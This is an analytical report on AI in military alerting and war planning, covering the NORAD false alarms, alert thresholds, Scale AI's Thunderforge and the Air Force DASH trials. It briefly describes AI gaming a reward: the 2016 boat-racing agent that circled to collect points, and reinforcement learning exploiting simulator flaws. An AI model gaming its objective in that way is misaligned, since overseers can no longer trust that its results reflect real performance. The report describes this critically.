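Cross-cueing therefore helps only to the extent that the sensors' errors are independent, and even a 10 per cent overlap removes most of the benefit. A test of the camera on ordinary traffic could easily fail to reveal this overlap. In use, the camera checks only tracks the radar has flagged, so the harmless objects it sees already looked suspicious to the radar. The 2 per cent error rate has to hold for those objects, which are probably harder to classify than average.

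Sensors that measure different physical properties are more likely to make different mistakes. Air defence operators around Washington, D.C., for example, can turn a camera towards a radar contact they cannot identify, according to Tom's Hardware. A flock of birds may look like a small aircraft on radar, but operators can recognise it in a clear picture.

Independence is harder to establish among software agents. Scale imagines a "swarm of agents" cross-checking the first sign of an attack, and its paper recommends combining models from different sources. Using different models should reduce the mistakes that come from any one of them, but it would not help if every agent read the same corrupted feed. An agent that passes on its conclusion as well as the coordinates could also bias the next agent towards the same mistake.

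### The nuclear false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

The US missile warning system relied on satellites to detect the heat of a rocket motor and ground radars to track the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater investigated a series of false alarms, and in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) they called this use of two kinds of sensor a fundamental design feature. Their figures show how rarely a warning meant an attack.

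Duty officers held 78 conferences about possible threats to North America in 1979 and another 69 in the first half of 1980. In those eighteen months, they also held 3,703 conferences about routine matters, such as harmless detections and changes to the sensors. Four alarms in 1979 and 1980 went to a higher-level threat assessment conference. No alarm had ever reached the final level, a missile attack conference that would include the president.

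Some of the alarms came from real missiles. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines as part of troop training, and one looked as if it might reach the United States. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Big Hole in NORAD*, the warning centre received reports of up to 600 real launches a year. Even a detector that never mistook anything else for a missile would have raised hundreds of alerts a year without an attack.

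During a false alarm on 9 November 1979, screens at several command posts showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. Software that simulated an attack had been running in a test on a NORAD computer, and its output had somehow reached the live display. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD could not reproduce the exact failure.

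Defence Secretary Harold Brown described the checks in a secret memo to President Carter, which Odom forwarded within the White House (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). Data from some sensors went straight to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. Officers there noticed anomalies within a minute. The satellites were working but had produced no data matching the launches on the screen, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines. Brown wrote that officials took less than six minutes to rule out an attack. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment eight minutes after the test data appeared.

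Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off during the alarm, though the president was not aboard. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that nuclear missile and bomber crews also went on alert. But Brown told Carter that the nuclear forces had taken no such steps, and his memo is probably the better evidence because he wrote it for the president within two weeks of the alarm.

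SAC did alert its bomber crews on 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., its display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and soon afterwards 200. SAC phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes, SAC still ordered the crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because bombers on the ground would have had only minutes to escape. According to Brown's account to Carter in the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), the Pentagon's display began showing missiles twelve minutes into the incident, then showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

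Hart and Goldwater list three reasons the officers concluded within minutes that the data was wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow any pattern an attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. It still took 32 minutes to end the threat assessment conference, and by then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip at NORAD. To test its communication lines, NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so its staff could not see what they were sending. Engineers installed a software fix after 3 June, but the same fault produced another false warning on 6 June, and SAC's crews started their engines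 again.

The direct sensor feeds helped because they bypassed the faulty computer. Two similar sensors that both reported through that computer would have been much less useful as a check. The protection was incomplete because only the satellites and one type of radar sent data directly to all the command posts. The other radars sent data only to NORAD. Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated a fact sheet describing a dedicated telephone link that would let the centres overrule false computer displays. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981), a report by Congress's audit office, lists further changes, including a new test message that no longer resembled an attack warning.

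In a memoir quoted by the National Security Archive, Robert Gates wrote that a call woke Brzezinski with a report of about 250 Soviet missiles, and that the president would have had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from phoning Carter when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive dates this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The number 2,200 would fit the June fault better than 250 does, since the chip was inserting 2s.

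In the Soviet Union, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov had less information. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the satellite warning system he was monitoring reported five American missiles. According to Commonplace Facts (2015), a popular-history blog, he had to report to the high command before he could get confirmation. He judged the alarm false on a hunch, reasoning that a real first strike would be massive.

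Petrov's reasoning was sound but limited. A real American attack was unlikely to produce a report of only five missiles. But the same reasoning would not have helped in November 1979, when the screens showed the kind of massive attack that officers had trained for. It could also have led him to dismiss a real attack that began with a few missiles.

Accounts disagree about how dangerous the American alarms were. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the June incidents had not brought the country close to nuclear war, because people had evaluated the data correctly at each step. The GAO testified in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose work the Archive summarises, argues that the alarms could have ended worse if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or serious political tension.

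Sagan's two conditions would have affected different parts of the arithmetic. A missile test would have given the sensors something real to detect, which might have seemed to confirm the false display. Political tension would have made the officers think an attack more likely before any alarm. Wright says that low tension in 1979 made them sceptical from the start. The same display could have been much more convincing in a crisis.

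### The trade-off between false alarms and missed threats

Most detectors give each track a score and raise an alert if the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed threats. Hart and Goldwater described this as a continuing problem for the warning satellites, which had to be sensitive enough to catch every launch without overloading the system with irrelevant detections.

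Suppose the radar's scores for threats and for harmless tracks each follow a bell curve, with the same spread. Moving the threshold would have these effects:

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Threats detected | Average time between missed threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 99.9% | 21 years |
| 1% | 100 | 99% | 2.7 years |
| 0.1% | 10 | 94% | 170 days |
| 0.01% | 1 | 82% | 57 days |

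A better test of the camera is whether adding it leaves fewer false alerts than raising the radar's threshold to catch the same share of threats. If an alert requires both sensors, the system catches about 94 per cent of threats, because each sensor misses some. The radar alone could catch the same share with a higher threshold, and would then give 10 false alerts a day. Adding an independent camera instead leaves only 2 a day. A camera that repeats half of the radar's mistakes leaves 51 a day, so the commander would do better to ignore it and raise the radar's threshold. With these numbers, the camera stops being worthwhile once it repeats about 8 per cent of the radar's mistakes. Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so the exact figure would vary.

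The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If missing a threat would do a million times as much harm as a wasted check, it is worth checking any track with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being hostile. A precision of 0.1 per cent may therefore be acceptable when an alert only turns a camera, but it would be far too low if the alert led directly to an attack. Low-precision alerts also use up people's time, and people may stop taking them seriously.

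Starting a bomber's engines falls between those extremes. Hart and Goldwater considered it prudent because crews could shut the engines down again and a surprise attack could destroy aircraft that stayed on the ground. After the June alarms, SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews. This check should have prevented some false starts, but in a real attack it would have left the bombers less time to escape.

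Missed warnings can be just as serious. On 7 December 1941, an American radar in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, but the officer who took the call dismissed the warning because he reasonably assumed they were American bombers due that morning. In June 1980, Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not "cause a real alarm to be ignored". Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack after a burst of false data, given the confusion they found among the staff.

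Filters can also hide a threat before anyone can review it, as NORAD's velocity gates probably hid some slow objects before 2023.

A detector may also miss threats that differ from those in its tests. PetaPixel's *U.S. Marines Outsmart AI Security Cameras by Hiding in a Cardboard Box* (2023) describes a trial by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent six days training a camera system on Marines walking around, and then eight Marines tried to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded, including two who somersaulted for 300 metres. Even if the system had detected 99 per cent of people walking normally, a commander could have inferred very little from that rate about how it would perform that day.

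### Why "normal" changes in wartime

False positive rates also change with conditions. Suppose a camera wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless objects for 22 hours a day, and 6.5 per cent during the two hours when the light is changing fastest. If traffic is steady, its average is 1 per cent, but more than half of its false alerts come in those two hours. A commander who knew only the average would not know when to put more people on watch.

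A sensor that is working properly can still make errors in unfamiliar conditions. In 1960, a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack. Engineers can correct such a problem once they understand it, but the GAO pointed out that no system can cover every exception.

War creates many such exceptions at once, and a baseline from peacetime traffic would soon be out of date. Merchant ships might leave their usual lanes or switch off their transponders to avoid attack. Jamming could shift the positions they report, and fishing boats might stay in port. Many harmless ships would then look anomalous.

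Suppose the radar's false positive rate rises from 1 to 5 per cent while threats become ten times as common. There would be one threat and about 500 false alerts a day. Precision would double, to about 0.2 per cent, because the higher base rate outweighs the higher false positive rate. But the watch officer would have five times as many false alerts to deal with, just when real threats are more common.

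Retraining the detector on wartime traffic would reduce the false alerts, but the new data would include hostile activity. If an enemy patrol boat approached the carrier group every night without attacking, a detector that updated its baseline each week would gradually treat the approach as normal, and the boat's score would be lowest on the night it attacked. A fixed rule, such as an alert for any unidentified vessel within a certain distance, would avoid this problem, but it would also flag every fishing boat that strayed too close.

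## How planning agents build and rank courses of action

Once watch officers have confirmed an alert, the commander needs options for responding to it. US headquarters that combine several armed services develop those options with the Joint Planning Process. Joint Publication 5-0, the US military's planning manual, divides it into seven steps:

1. Planning initiation: a commander or senior leader orders the staff to start.
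2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the force has to achieve, what limits it faces, and what it has to assume.
3. Course of action development: the staff drafts several ways to do it.
4. Course of action analysis and wargaming: the staff plays each option against likely enemy responses.
5. Course of action comparison: the staff scores the options against criteria such as risk and speed.
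6. Course of action approval: the commander picks one, often with changes.
7. Plan or order development: the staff turns the choice into detailed instructions.

The manual also requires each option to be adequate for the mission, feasible with the available forces, acceptable in cost and risk, complete, and clearly different from the other options.

Scale AI's claim that a theatre-level plan can take up to two years is believable as an upper limit. In October 2002, General Peter Pace, vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld wanted first versions of revised war plans within six months instead of on a two-year cycle. The U.S. Army's *ALL ACCORDING TO PLAN* reports that in November 2001, Rumsfeld and General Tommy Franks found that the plan for invading Iraq had barely changed since 1991, despite an update in 1998. Updating it again took about a year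 and four months.

Agents could shorten only part of that time. Rumsfeld's later reforms added meetings at which commanders reviewed a draft with the defence secretary to keep the plan in line with policy. Faster drafting would not shorten those meetings or help persuade an ally to open its airfields.

In a crisis, staffs adapt existing concepts within days or hours, so two years is also the wrong comparison there. Lower levels of command work to even shorter deadlines. An air operations centre typically takes about 72 hours to plan a day's missions. Army commanders try to use no more than a third of the time before an operation for their own planning, so a brigade with 48 hours' notice would use 16 and leave the rest to its battalions. Software that tests a plan in six hours would greatly speed up theatre planning but might be of little use to the brigade.

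Simulation belongs mainly to the fourth step, and Scale AI says it is often the first thing staffs abandon in a crisis. A plausible reason is that many of the models need an expert to load the data, start the run and interpret the output, and a run can take days. If a commander has to decide tomorrow, the staff will probably talk through the enemy's likely moves around a map instead.

### Thunderforge's design

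The Defense Innovation Unit invited bids for Thunderforge in 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the military wanted software that could summarise planning information, find patterns in it, draft plans and orders, and wargame courses of action automatically. Scale leads the project, and both Scale and Microsoft supply language models. The defence company Anduril supplies Lattice, a platform for combining and sharing data. The first users are US Indo-Pacific Command and US European Command. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* noted that neither the government nor Scale disclosed the contract's value.

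The project's emphasis seems to have shifted since Scale won the contract. At the time, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, the language models would mainly extract key details from masses of written reports and draft documents for officers to review. In its white paper, Scale now plays down the paperwork, which it says AI can already do "with ease", and presents Thunderforge as a tool for steps that need more judgement, such as developing courses of action.

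Agents may still be most useful at first for paperwork. In the Belfer Center's *AI's New Frontier in War Planning*, the military fellows Rich Farnell and Kira Coffey argue that agents could save hundreds of working hours in each planning cycle by producing the orders that follow from a decision. They give no measurements to support this estimate. An officer can check a draft order against the plan the commander approved, but has nothing comparable for checking a ranking of plans.

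Scale describes three layers in the system. The top layer is a plain-language interface, where a planner might ask what would happen if the force lost a port for a week.

Below it, agents call the simulation servers and summarise the results. For the port question, an agent would have to identify the right port, decide whether "lose" means no cargo or half the usual cargo, and convert the answer into the simulator's input format. Specialists called operations research analysts do this now. Scale considers it an advantage that planners could start a run without them. But a good analyst also knows which questions a model can't answer, and might have told the planner that this model assumes every port has unlimited fuel. An agent would need that knowledge written down somewhere, and would have to use it.

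The bottom layer is the simulations. One of the first that Scale is connecting to Thunderforge is SAFE-SiM (Secure Advanced Framework and Environment for Simulation and Modeling), which DARPA developed. It covers operations from the seafloor to space, including cyber and electronic warfare, in a single framework and works across several classification levels. Analysts can use it to estimate how effective a mission is likely to be or to compare mixes of forces and supplies.

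SAFE-SiM runs faster than real time, but Scale does not say how much faster. At 100 times real time, a ten-day campaign would take 2.4 hours to simulate. Testing 1,000 versions of the campaign 100 times each would need 240,000 hours of computing, or a day on 10,000 machines. Scale calls the future planning process "instantaneous" in one part of its paper and promises validated plans in "hours or days" in another. Hours or days seems much more realistic for a large campaign, but that is far slower than machine speed.

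The agents were not yet fully connected to the simulations in 2025. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*, which quotes an IEEE Spectrum article, describes agents that criticise war plans from the viewpoint of different military domains and flag weaknesses that planners have missed. It describes querying internal databases and running military simulations as future capabilities. Even so, Indo-Pacific Command planned to use Thunderforge's tools in an exercise that year, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025).

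Like Scale, the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory is trying to link language models to simulators. CSIAC's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* describes the lab's work to add them to AFSIM, a simulation framework the US military commonly uses to model weapons and battles.

### One plan from intent to ranked options

Suppose the commander in the strait has to bring six supply ships through within 48 hours. Her intent, the short statement of what she wants to achieve, is for all six to arrive and for her force not to fire first.

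A drafting agent would begin by turning this into something a simulator can score. A run succeeds if all six ships arrive within 48 hours, and the simulated escorts may fire only after an attack. This step is easy to get wrong. If the agent required only most of the ships to arrive, the system could recommend sacrificing one.

The agent then drafts three options. The convoy could use the northern channel at night, use the southern channel by day with fighters overhead, or wait a day for another escort. Other agents check the ships' speeds and fuel, reject any impossible options, and convert each remaining option into a list of routes, timings and rules. The simulator runs each one 100 times, varying chance factors such as the weather and whether a radar detects a missile.

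Next, the agents change the assumptions. In one set of runs, no tanker aircraft is available, so the fighters have to leave early. In another, an enemy submarine is waiting in the southern channel. These invented results show the share of runs in which the convoy succeeds:

| Option | Expected conditions | No tanker aircraft | Submarine in the south |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northern channel at night | 62% | 62% | 60% |
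| Southern channel by day | 72% | 44% | 40% |
| Wait for another escort | 64% | 56% | 50% |

The southern channel looks best only if nothing goes wrong. An agent could draft a fourth option, such as sending a helicopter to search for submarines first, and run the simulations again. The planner would then receive the ranked options, ideally with the whole table.

The table is the most useful part because a ranking based only on expected conditions would put the southern channel first and hide how much it depends on a tanker aircraft. A human staff could find the same weakness in a wargame but would rarely have time to try every option under dozens of conditions.

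### Ways to generate the options

A language model can draft options directly from written guidance. In *COA-GPT* (2024), Goecks and Waytowich of the US Army's research laboratory had OpenAI's GPT-4 models plan a battle in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II. The models produced plans in seconds and achieved the mission's objectives better than the reinforcement learning agents they were compared with, though they lost more of their own troops. Models have improved a great deal since then. The method can still use any instruction that someone can write down, but it still doesn't guarantee that the plan is feasible.

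Search and optimisation methods start from a formal description of the problem, which lists the ships, channels and timings and defines a score to maximise. Militaries have used such methods for decades; DARPA's DART, a tool for scheduling transport, helped the US military move people and supplies for the Gulf War in 1991. These methods can sometimes prove that no better schedule exists, but the proof applies only to the problem as described, and some instructions, such as to avoid embarrassing an ally, are hard to express as constraints.

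Newer systems combine the two methods. In Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), language models propose changes to a computer program, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. It found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method. A planning system could work the same way with a simulator as the evaluator, although a war simulator can only estimate how a plan would turn out, while a computer can check a matrix calculation exactly.

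In reinforcement learning, software plays a simulated battle many times and learns which moves bring rewards. It may discover tactics that no planner would think of, but also flaws in the simulator, as an OpenAI agent did in 2016 when it learned to circle and collect points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. Long operations are hard to learn because a reward may come hundreds of moves after the decision that earned it. Black and Darken of the Naval Postgraduate School wrote in *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) that reinforcement learning had yet to reach human level on the long, complex tasks typical of combat simulations. They were trying to improve it by dividing decisions among several levels, much as a chain of command does.

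Thunderforge's designers also want agents to criticise one another's work. Evidence from other fields suggests that debate itself may add little. In *Debate or Vote* (2025), Choi, Zhu and Li tested groups of language models on seven sets of questions and found that a simple majority vote produced most of the improvement usually credited to debate. Planning differs in an important way because the critics can have different information. A logistics agent that looks up the fuel stocks can find a real error in the convoy plan, while three copies of the same model reading the same draft are more likely to share its mistake.

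The number of options a system generates is a poor measure of its value, whichever method it uses. Scale AI imagines a "planning multiverse" of thousands or hundreds of thousands of permutations. Most of these would fail the manual's requirement that options be clearly different, because leaving at 21:10 instead of 21:00 is not a new course of action. Permutations are useful for testing how fragile an option is. But a commander choosing between options needs only a few, so a person or the system has to decide which ones she sees.

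### What "validated" and "probability-weighted" can mean

Scale promises "validated, confidence-bound" courses of action and "probability-weighted analysis". A commander could take these phrases to mean that the system estimates her chance of winning, so it matters what the numbers measure.

The Pentagon defines validation as determining how accurately a model represents the real world for a particular intended use, so running a plan through a validated model doesn't validate the plan. A model that predicts fuel consumption well might be valid for planning a convoy's supplies but useless for predicting whether the enemy will attack it. Engineers can validate some components, such as a radar's range, against tests, but no one can validate the predicted outcome of a war between the United States and China this way, because there has never been one with modern weapons.

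Chance also affects the results. If a plan's true probability of success in the simulator is $p$, the standard error of an estimate from $n$ independent runs is:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.5$ and $n=100$, this is 0.05, or 5 percentage points. For the convoy, the southern channel leads by 10 points under expected conditions, but the standard error of the difference between the two routes is about 6.6 points, so the northern channel could easily be just as good, even in the simulator.

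The problem grows when a system tests many plans and picks the winner. Suppose it runs 1,000 plans 100 times each, and every one has exactly a 50 per cent chance of success. Some will be lucky. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-looking plan will appear to succeed about 66 per cent of the time:

$$0.50+3.24\times0.05\approx0.66$$

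Smith and Winkler called this effect the "optimizer's curse" in a 2006 paper of that name. It depends on both the number of plans and the number of runs. The table shows the average score of the apparent winner when every plan really has a 50 per cent chance:

| Runs per plan | 10 plans | 100 plans | 1,000 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58% | 62% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| 10,000 | 51% | 51% | 52% |

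The system can easily correct the exaggerated score by running the winner another 100 times and ignoring the original results. The winner's average score will then fall back to 50 per cent.

A good plan that the first round missed is harder to recover. Suppose one of the 1,000 plans has a true success rate of 60 per cent and the rest have 50 per cent. With 100 runs each, the better plan would come first only about one time in eight. With 1,000 runs each, it would almost always come first, but the test would take ten times as much computing. A sensible system would give most of the extra runs to the leading plans and stop testing the worst ones.

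More runs make the simulator's estimate more precise, but they don't correct an error in the model. Suppose the southern option succeeds only if the escorts stop all eight missiles that the enemy fires. The escorts launch two interceptors at each missile, and the simulator assumes that each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. Each missile then has a 4 per cent chance of getting through, and the convoy's chance of surviving is $0.96^8$, or about 72 per cent. If the interceptors really hit only 60 per cent of the time, each missile has a 16 per cent chance of getting through, and the convoy's chance falls to $0.84^8$, or about 25 per cent. The simulator would still estimate about 72 per cent, even after a million runs.

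Ranking also makes this worse, because a model is usually wrong by different amounts for different plans. If 1,000 plans all have a true 50 per cent chance of success, and the simulator's errors are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, the top plan will appear to have about an 82 per cent chance, however many runs the system does. The top plan will probably be one that relies on whatever the simulator overrates most, such as the interceptors. The best defence is to test the leading plans in a second model that different people built on different assumptions, and to be suspicious of any plan that does well in only one of the two.

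A probability-weighted ranking can change with the weights. If the staff gives the expected conditions a probability of 60 per cent and each of the two problems 20 per cent, the northern channel leads the southern by 61.6 per cent to 60. If they give the expected conditions 80 per cent and each problem 10, the southern channel leads by 66 per cent to 61.8. The weights are inputs to the simulator, so they have to come from an intelligence estimate or from a language model, whose figures may be guesses.

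The submarine is harder to plan for than the weather because its captain is also making choices. If he expects the Americans to follow the highest-ranked option, he will wait in the southern channel. The southern option's chance would then be 40 per cent, whatever weights the staff had used. A planner could instead ask the system for the option with the best worst case, which here is the northern channel.

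Simulation is still useful. It can show that a plan runs out of fuel on the second day, or that it fails whenever one tanker aircraft is missing. Such findings often hold even when the probabilities are moderately wrong, and they are much stronger evidence than a single percentage at the top of a ranked list.

### Plans that update themselves

If Scale AI manages to connect alerting to planning, an alert about the submarine would lead planning agents to lower the southern channel's score, rerun the simulations and send the commander a new ranking. Scale calls the result a "living" plan that could "self-heal".

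DARPA tried something similar in Deep Green, a programme that began around 2008. A commander would sketch a course of action on a map, and a simulator called Blitzkrieg would generate many ways the battle could develop. Another component, Crystal Ball, would compare these with reports from the real battle, estimate which were becoming more likely, and warn the commander when she needed new options. The full system never entered service. Language models could remove one of its difficulties because they can read written reports that don't follow a fixed format, but several others remain.

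The plan would first need a machine-readable list of its own assumptions. If no one has recorded that the southern option depends on a tanker aircraft, an agent cannot reliably connect a grounded tanker to that option. The simulator would also need a current picture of the battle that includes what the force does not know. A submarine that a sensor detected six hours ago could now be anywhere within a large area, so starting every run with it at its last known position would make the results look more precise than they are.

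False alerts would then cause needless changes of plan. If each of the earlier radar's 100 or so daily false alerts started a new round of planning, the staff would have a new ranking to consider about every 15 minutes. To avoid this, the system would need to wait for other sensors to confirm an alert, which would delay its response to a real attack.

Even without false alerts, a plan could keep changing because of sampling error. If two options are equally good and the system reruns both every hour, the higher-scoring option will change about half the time. The system would then recommend about a dozen changes a day, none of them useful. Requiring a new option to lead by at least 15 points would prevent most of these changes when each option gets 100 runs.

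Changing a plan also causes problems that the simulator may not include. Ships that are halfway up one channel lose hours by turning back. Each subordinate headquarters has to change its own plan too, and a unit that has lost communications will keep following the old one. A system that updated itself would therefore need to account for these problems and identify which parts of the plan the force can no longer change.

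### Whether a faster staff would be a better one

Some advocates want to change the staff as well as its tools. In the CSIS report *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen and Strohmeyer argue that a staff system dating back to Napoleon is too slow for modern war and that large central headquarters are vulnerable to Chinese missiles and cyberattacks. They compare three designs for smaller staffs that use AI and favour the one they call "Adaptive". The Pentagon's AI office, which paid for the research, and Strohmeyer's employer, Scale, both had a stake in the answer. The argument about vulnerability is still strong, because a headquarters of fifty people is easier to hide than one of a thousand, regardless of how well agents plan.

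Liikola and Blomvall (2025) go further in *Beyond Linear Planning*, published by Marine Corps University Press. They object to planning in a fixed sequence towards a fixed objective, because an enemy adapts and his most vulnerable point keeps moving. They want people and agents to plan continuously instead, and to change their objectives as the war changes. Much of this is abstract, but they usefully warn that headquarters that use AI mainly to reduce and simplify data risk returning to the mechanical style of planning they wanted to escape. A system that fixes one measure of success and ranks thousands of plans against it seems to fit that description.

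The main objection to this is that planning does more than produce a plan. President Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied landings in Normandy, said in 1957 that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything", because an emergency never happens the way people planned for. In a slow wargame of the convoy, the intelligence officer explains why she expects a submarine, and the logistics officer learns that the plan depends on one tanker aircraft. If the tanker breaks down and the radios fail, both already know what to do, while officers who received the same plan at the top of a ranked list might not.

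Supporters of agents reasonably answer that agents would take over tedious data collection, while officers would still debate the plans together. Headquarters staffs spend much of their time gathering data from incompatible computer systems, which teaches them very little about the enemy. Breaking Defense reports that this can take hundreds of hours, and that the Pentagon wants AI to give staffs more time to think.

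That could work if headquarters used the time this way, but they are likely to face pressure to finish planning sooner instead. If agents cut a month of planning to three days, a commander who fears that the enemy is moving faster will want the plan in three days. Cutting the staff at the same time would leave fewer people who had worked through the plan. Jensen and Strohmeyer themselves want officers to verify the agents' recommendations and take over if the networks fail. Those officers would need to have practised planning without the agents, which takes time that the agents were meant to save.

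## What trials and early use have shown

Most published figures on AI planning come from the US Air Force's DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments. In each one, software developers spend about two weeks in Las Vegas building tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. The battle managers then try the tools in a simulated war. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) reports that the Air Force has divided command and control into 52 decisions. Each 2025 experiment tested software for one of them.

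The Air Force has released its results in press articles and interviews with officers, which include impressive numbers but little explanation of how evaluators arrived at them.

### Fast options and subtle errors

The first DASH experiment took place in April 2025 with US and Canadian personnel, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). The tools had to pick out objects that called for action and recommend what to do about them, the closest any DASH task has come to alerting. The Air Force claimed that the tools made decisions seven times faster, Breaking Defense reported in *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. The Air Force also claimed that the tools made no more mistakes than people did.

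For DASH-2 in July 2025, six companies and one Air Force team built tools that chose the best available weapon for a target. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber operations. Battle managers tried each tool in 45-minute simulations, often with its developers sitting beside them. When a new task arrived, the tool ranked the weapons and often explained the ranking.

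In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, says that staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. The software was about 400 times as fast per option.

Other figures from the same experiment don't match. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind DASH, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster", and a battle manager told the outlet that the job took about ten minutes without AI. A sixteen-fold speedup would cut 16 minutes to one minute, not eight seconds. Perhaps the general was timing the software alone and the colonel a crew using it, since the final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools. This is a guess, though, because Ohlund referred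 only to the machines.

General Claude also said that some of the software's options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor, which the software chose without allowing for cloud. An officer could easily miss this kind of mistake, because the option looks sensible to anyone who doesn't know how the sensor works. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that the tools sometimes gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise a message. He took this as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better.

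The official account was more positive. Deb Henley, of the Air Force's public affairs staff, reported that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance" (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*). This is compatible with General Claude's remarks, because people also make mistakes under pressure. But at the same error rate, software that produces more options also produces more bad ones. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. One company's recommendations were valid about 70 per cent of the time. At that rate, an officer would have to find about one bad option among three, or about 90 among 300. Ranking the options helps only if it puts the bad ones near the bottom.

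According to Henley, one change to that company's algorithm would have raised its validity to more than 90 per cent. That is encouraging for software that developers wrote in two weeks, but the figure is an estimate, not a new test result.

The Air Force also uses "course of action" for something much smaller than the plans in the Joint Planning Process. Matching a weapon to a target is closer to one line of such a plan, so the speed of DASH-2's tools is little evidence of how quickly software could plan a campaign. It is also unclear how many of the tools were agents, because the Air Force has kept the companies anonymous and a conventional program that scores combinations of aircraft and weapons could easily produce a solution every 0.6 seconds. DASH-2 is good evidence that software can list tactical options quickly, but weaker evidence that language models can plan.

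Some of the benefit came from suggesting options that people might overlook. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew. A tool that reminded him of the satellite could be useful even if it saved no time.

### The 97 per cent result

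DASH-3, in September 2025, required more complete plans. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley describes a bomber that could attack from several directions, each with different risks and needs for refuelling, surveillance and cyber support. Seven teams built tools, and US, Canadian and British personnel took part. The tools produced plans in less than a minute, compared with around 19 minutes for people. Evaluators rated 97 per cent of the best tool's options viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the options people produced.

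The two percentages compare unevenly, because one is the best tool's score and the other is for people in general. The Air Force has not published scores for the other tools or the number of options behind either percentage. Picking the top scorer exaggerates its score, as it does when a simulator ranks plans. If 90 per cent of each of the seven tools' options were really valid, and evaluators rated 30 options from each tool, the highest score would average about 97 per cent. Even allowing for that much luck, the gap between the software and the people would still be very large.

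The test conditions probably explain more of the AI tools' advantage. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, Ohlund says his team deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under stress, with an hour to solve the problems. The scenarios included a strange electromagnetic signal and a disabled Navy ship adrift. Most participants knew air operations best, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Participants had about 20 pages of documents to read beforehand, including spreadsheets on how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. They often forgot or misremembered the details, while the best tools retained all of them.

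The software received the same documents as the crews, but the company with the best tool had reformatted all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The "less than a minute" does not seem to include that work. The data was also an unclassified substitute for what crews normally use, and a joint headquarters would have a naval officer and a jamming specialist to ask. The result therefore suggests that software with well-prepared data can beat a small crew working outside its expertise. This is useful to know because war is also stressful and unfamiliar, and crews do end up in that position, but a full staff would be much harder to beat.

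DASH-3 also can't show whether developers had fixed the kind of error that General Claude described. The simulation could not fully include weather, so people added effects such as a closed airfield by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output presented as fact). The briefing documents may have helped, because models tend to hallucinate less when they have to work from a dataset that people have checked.

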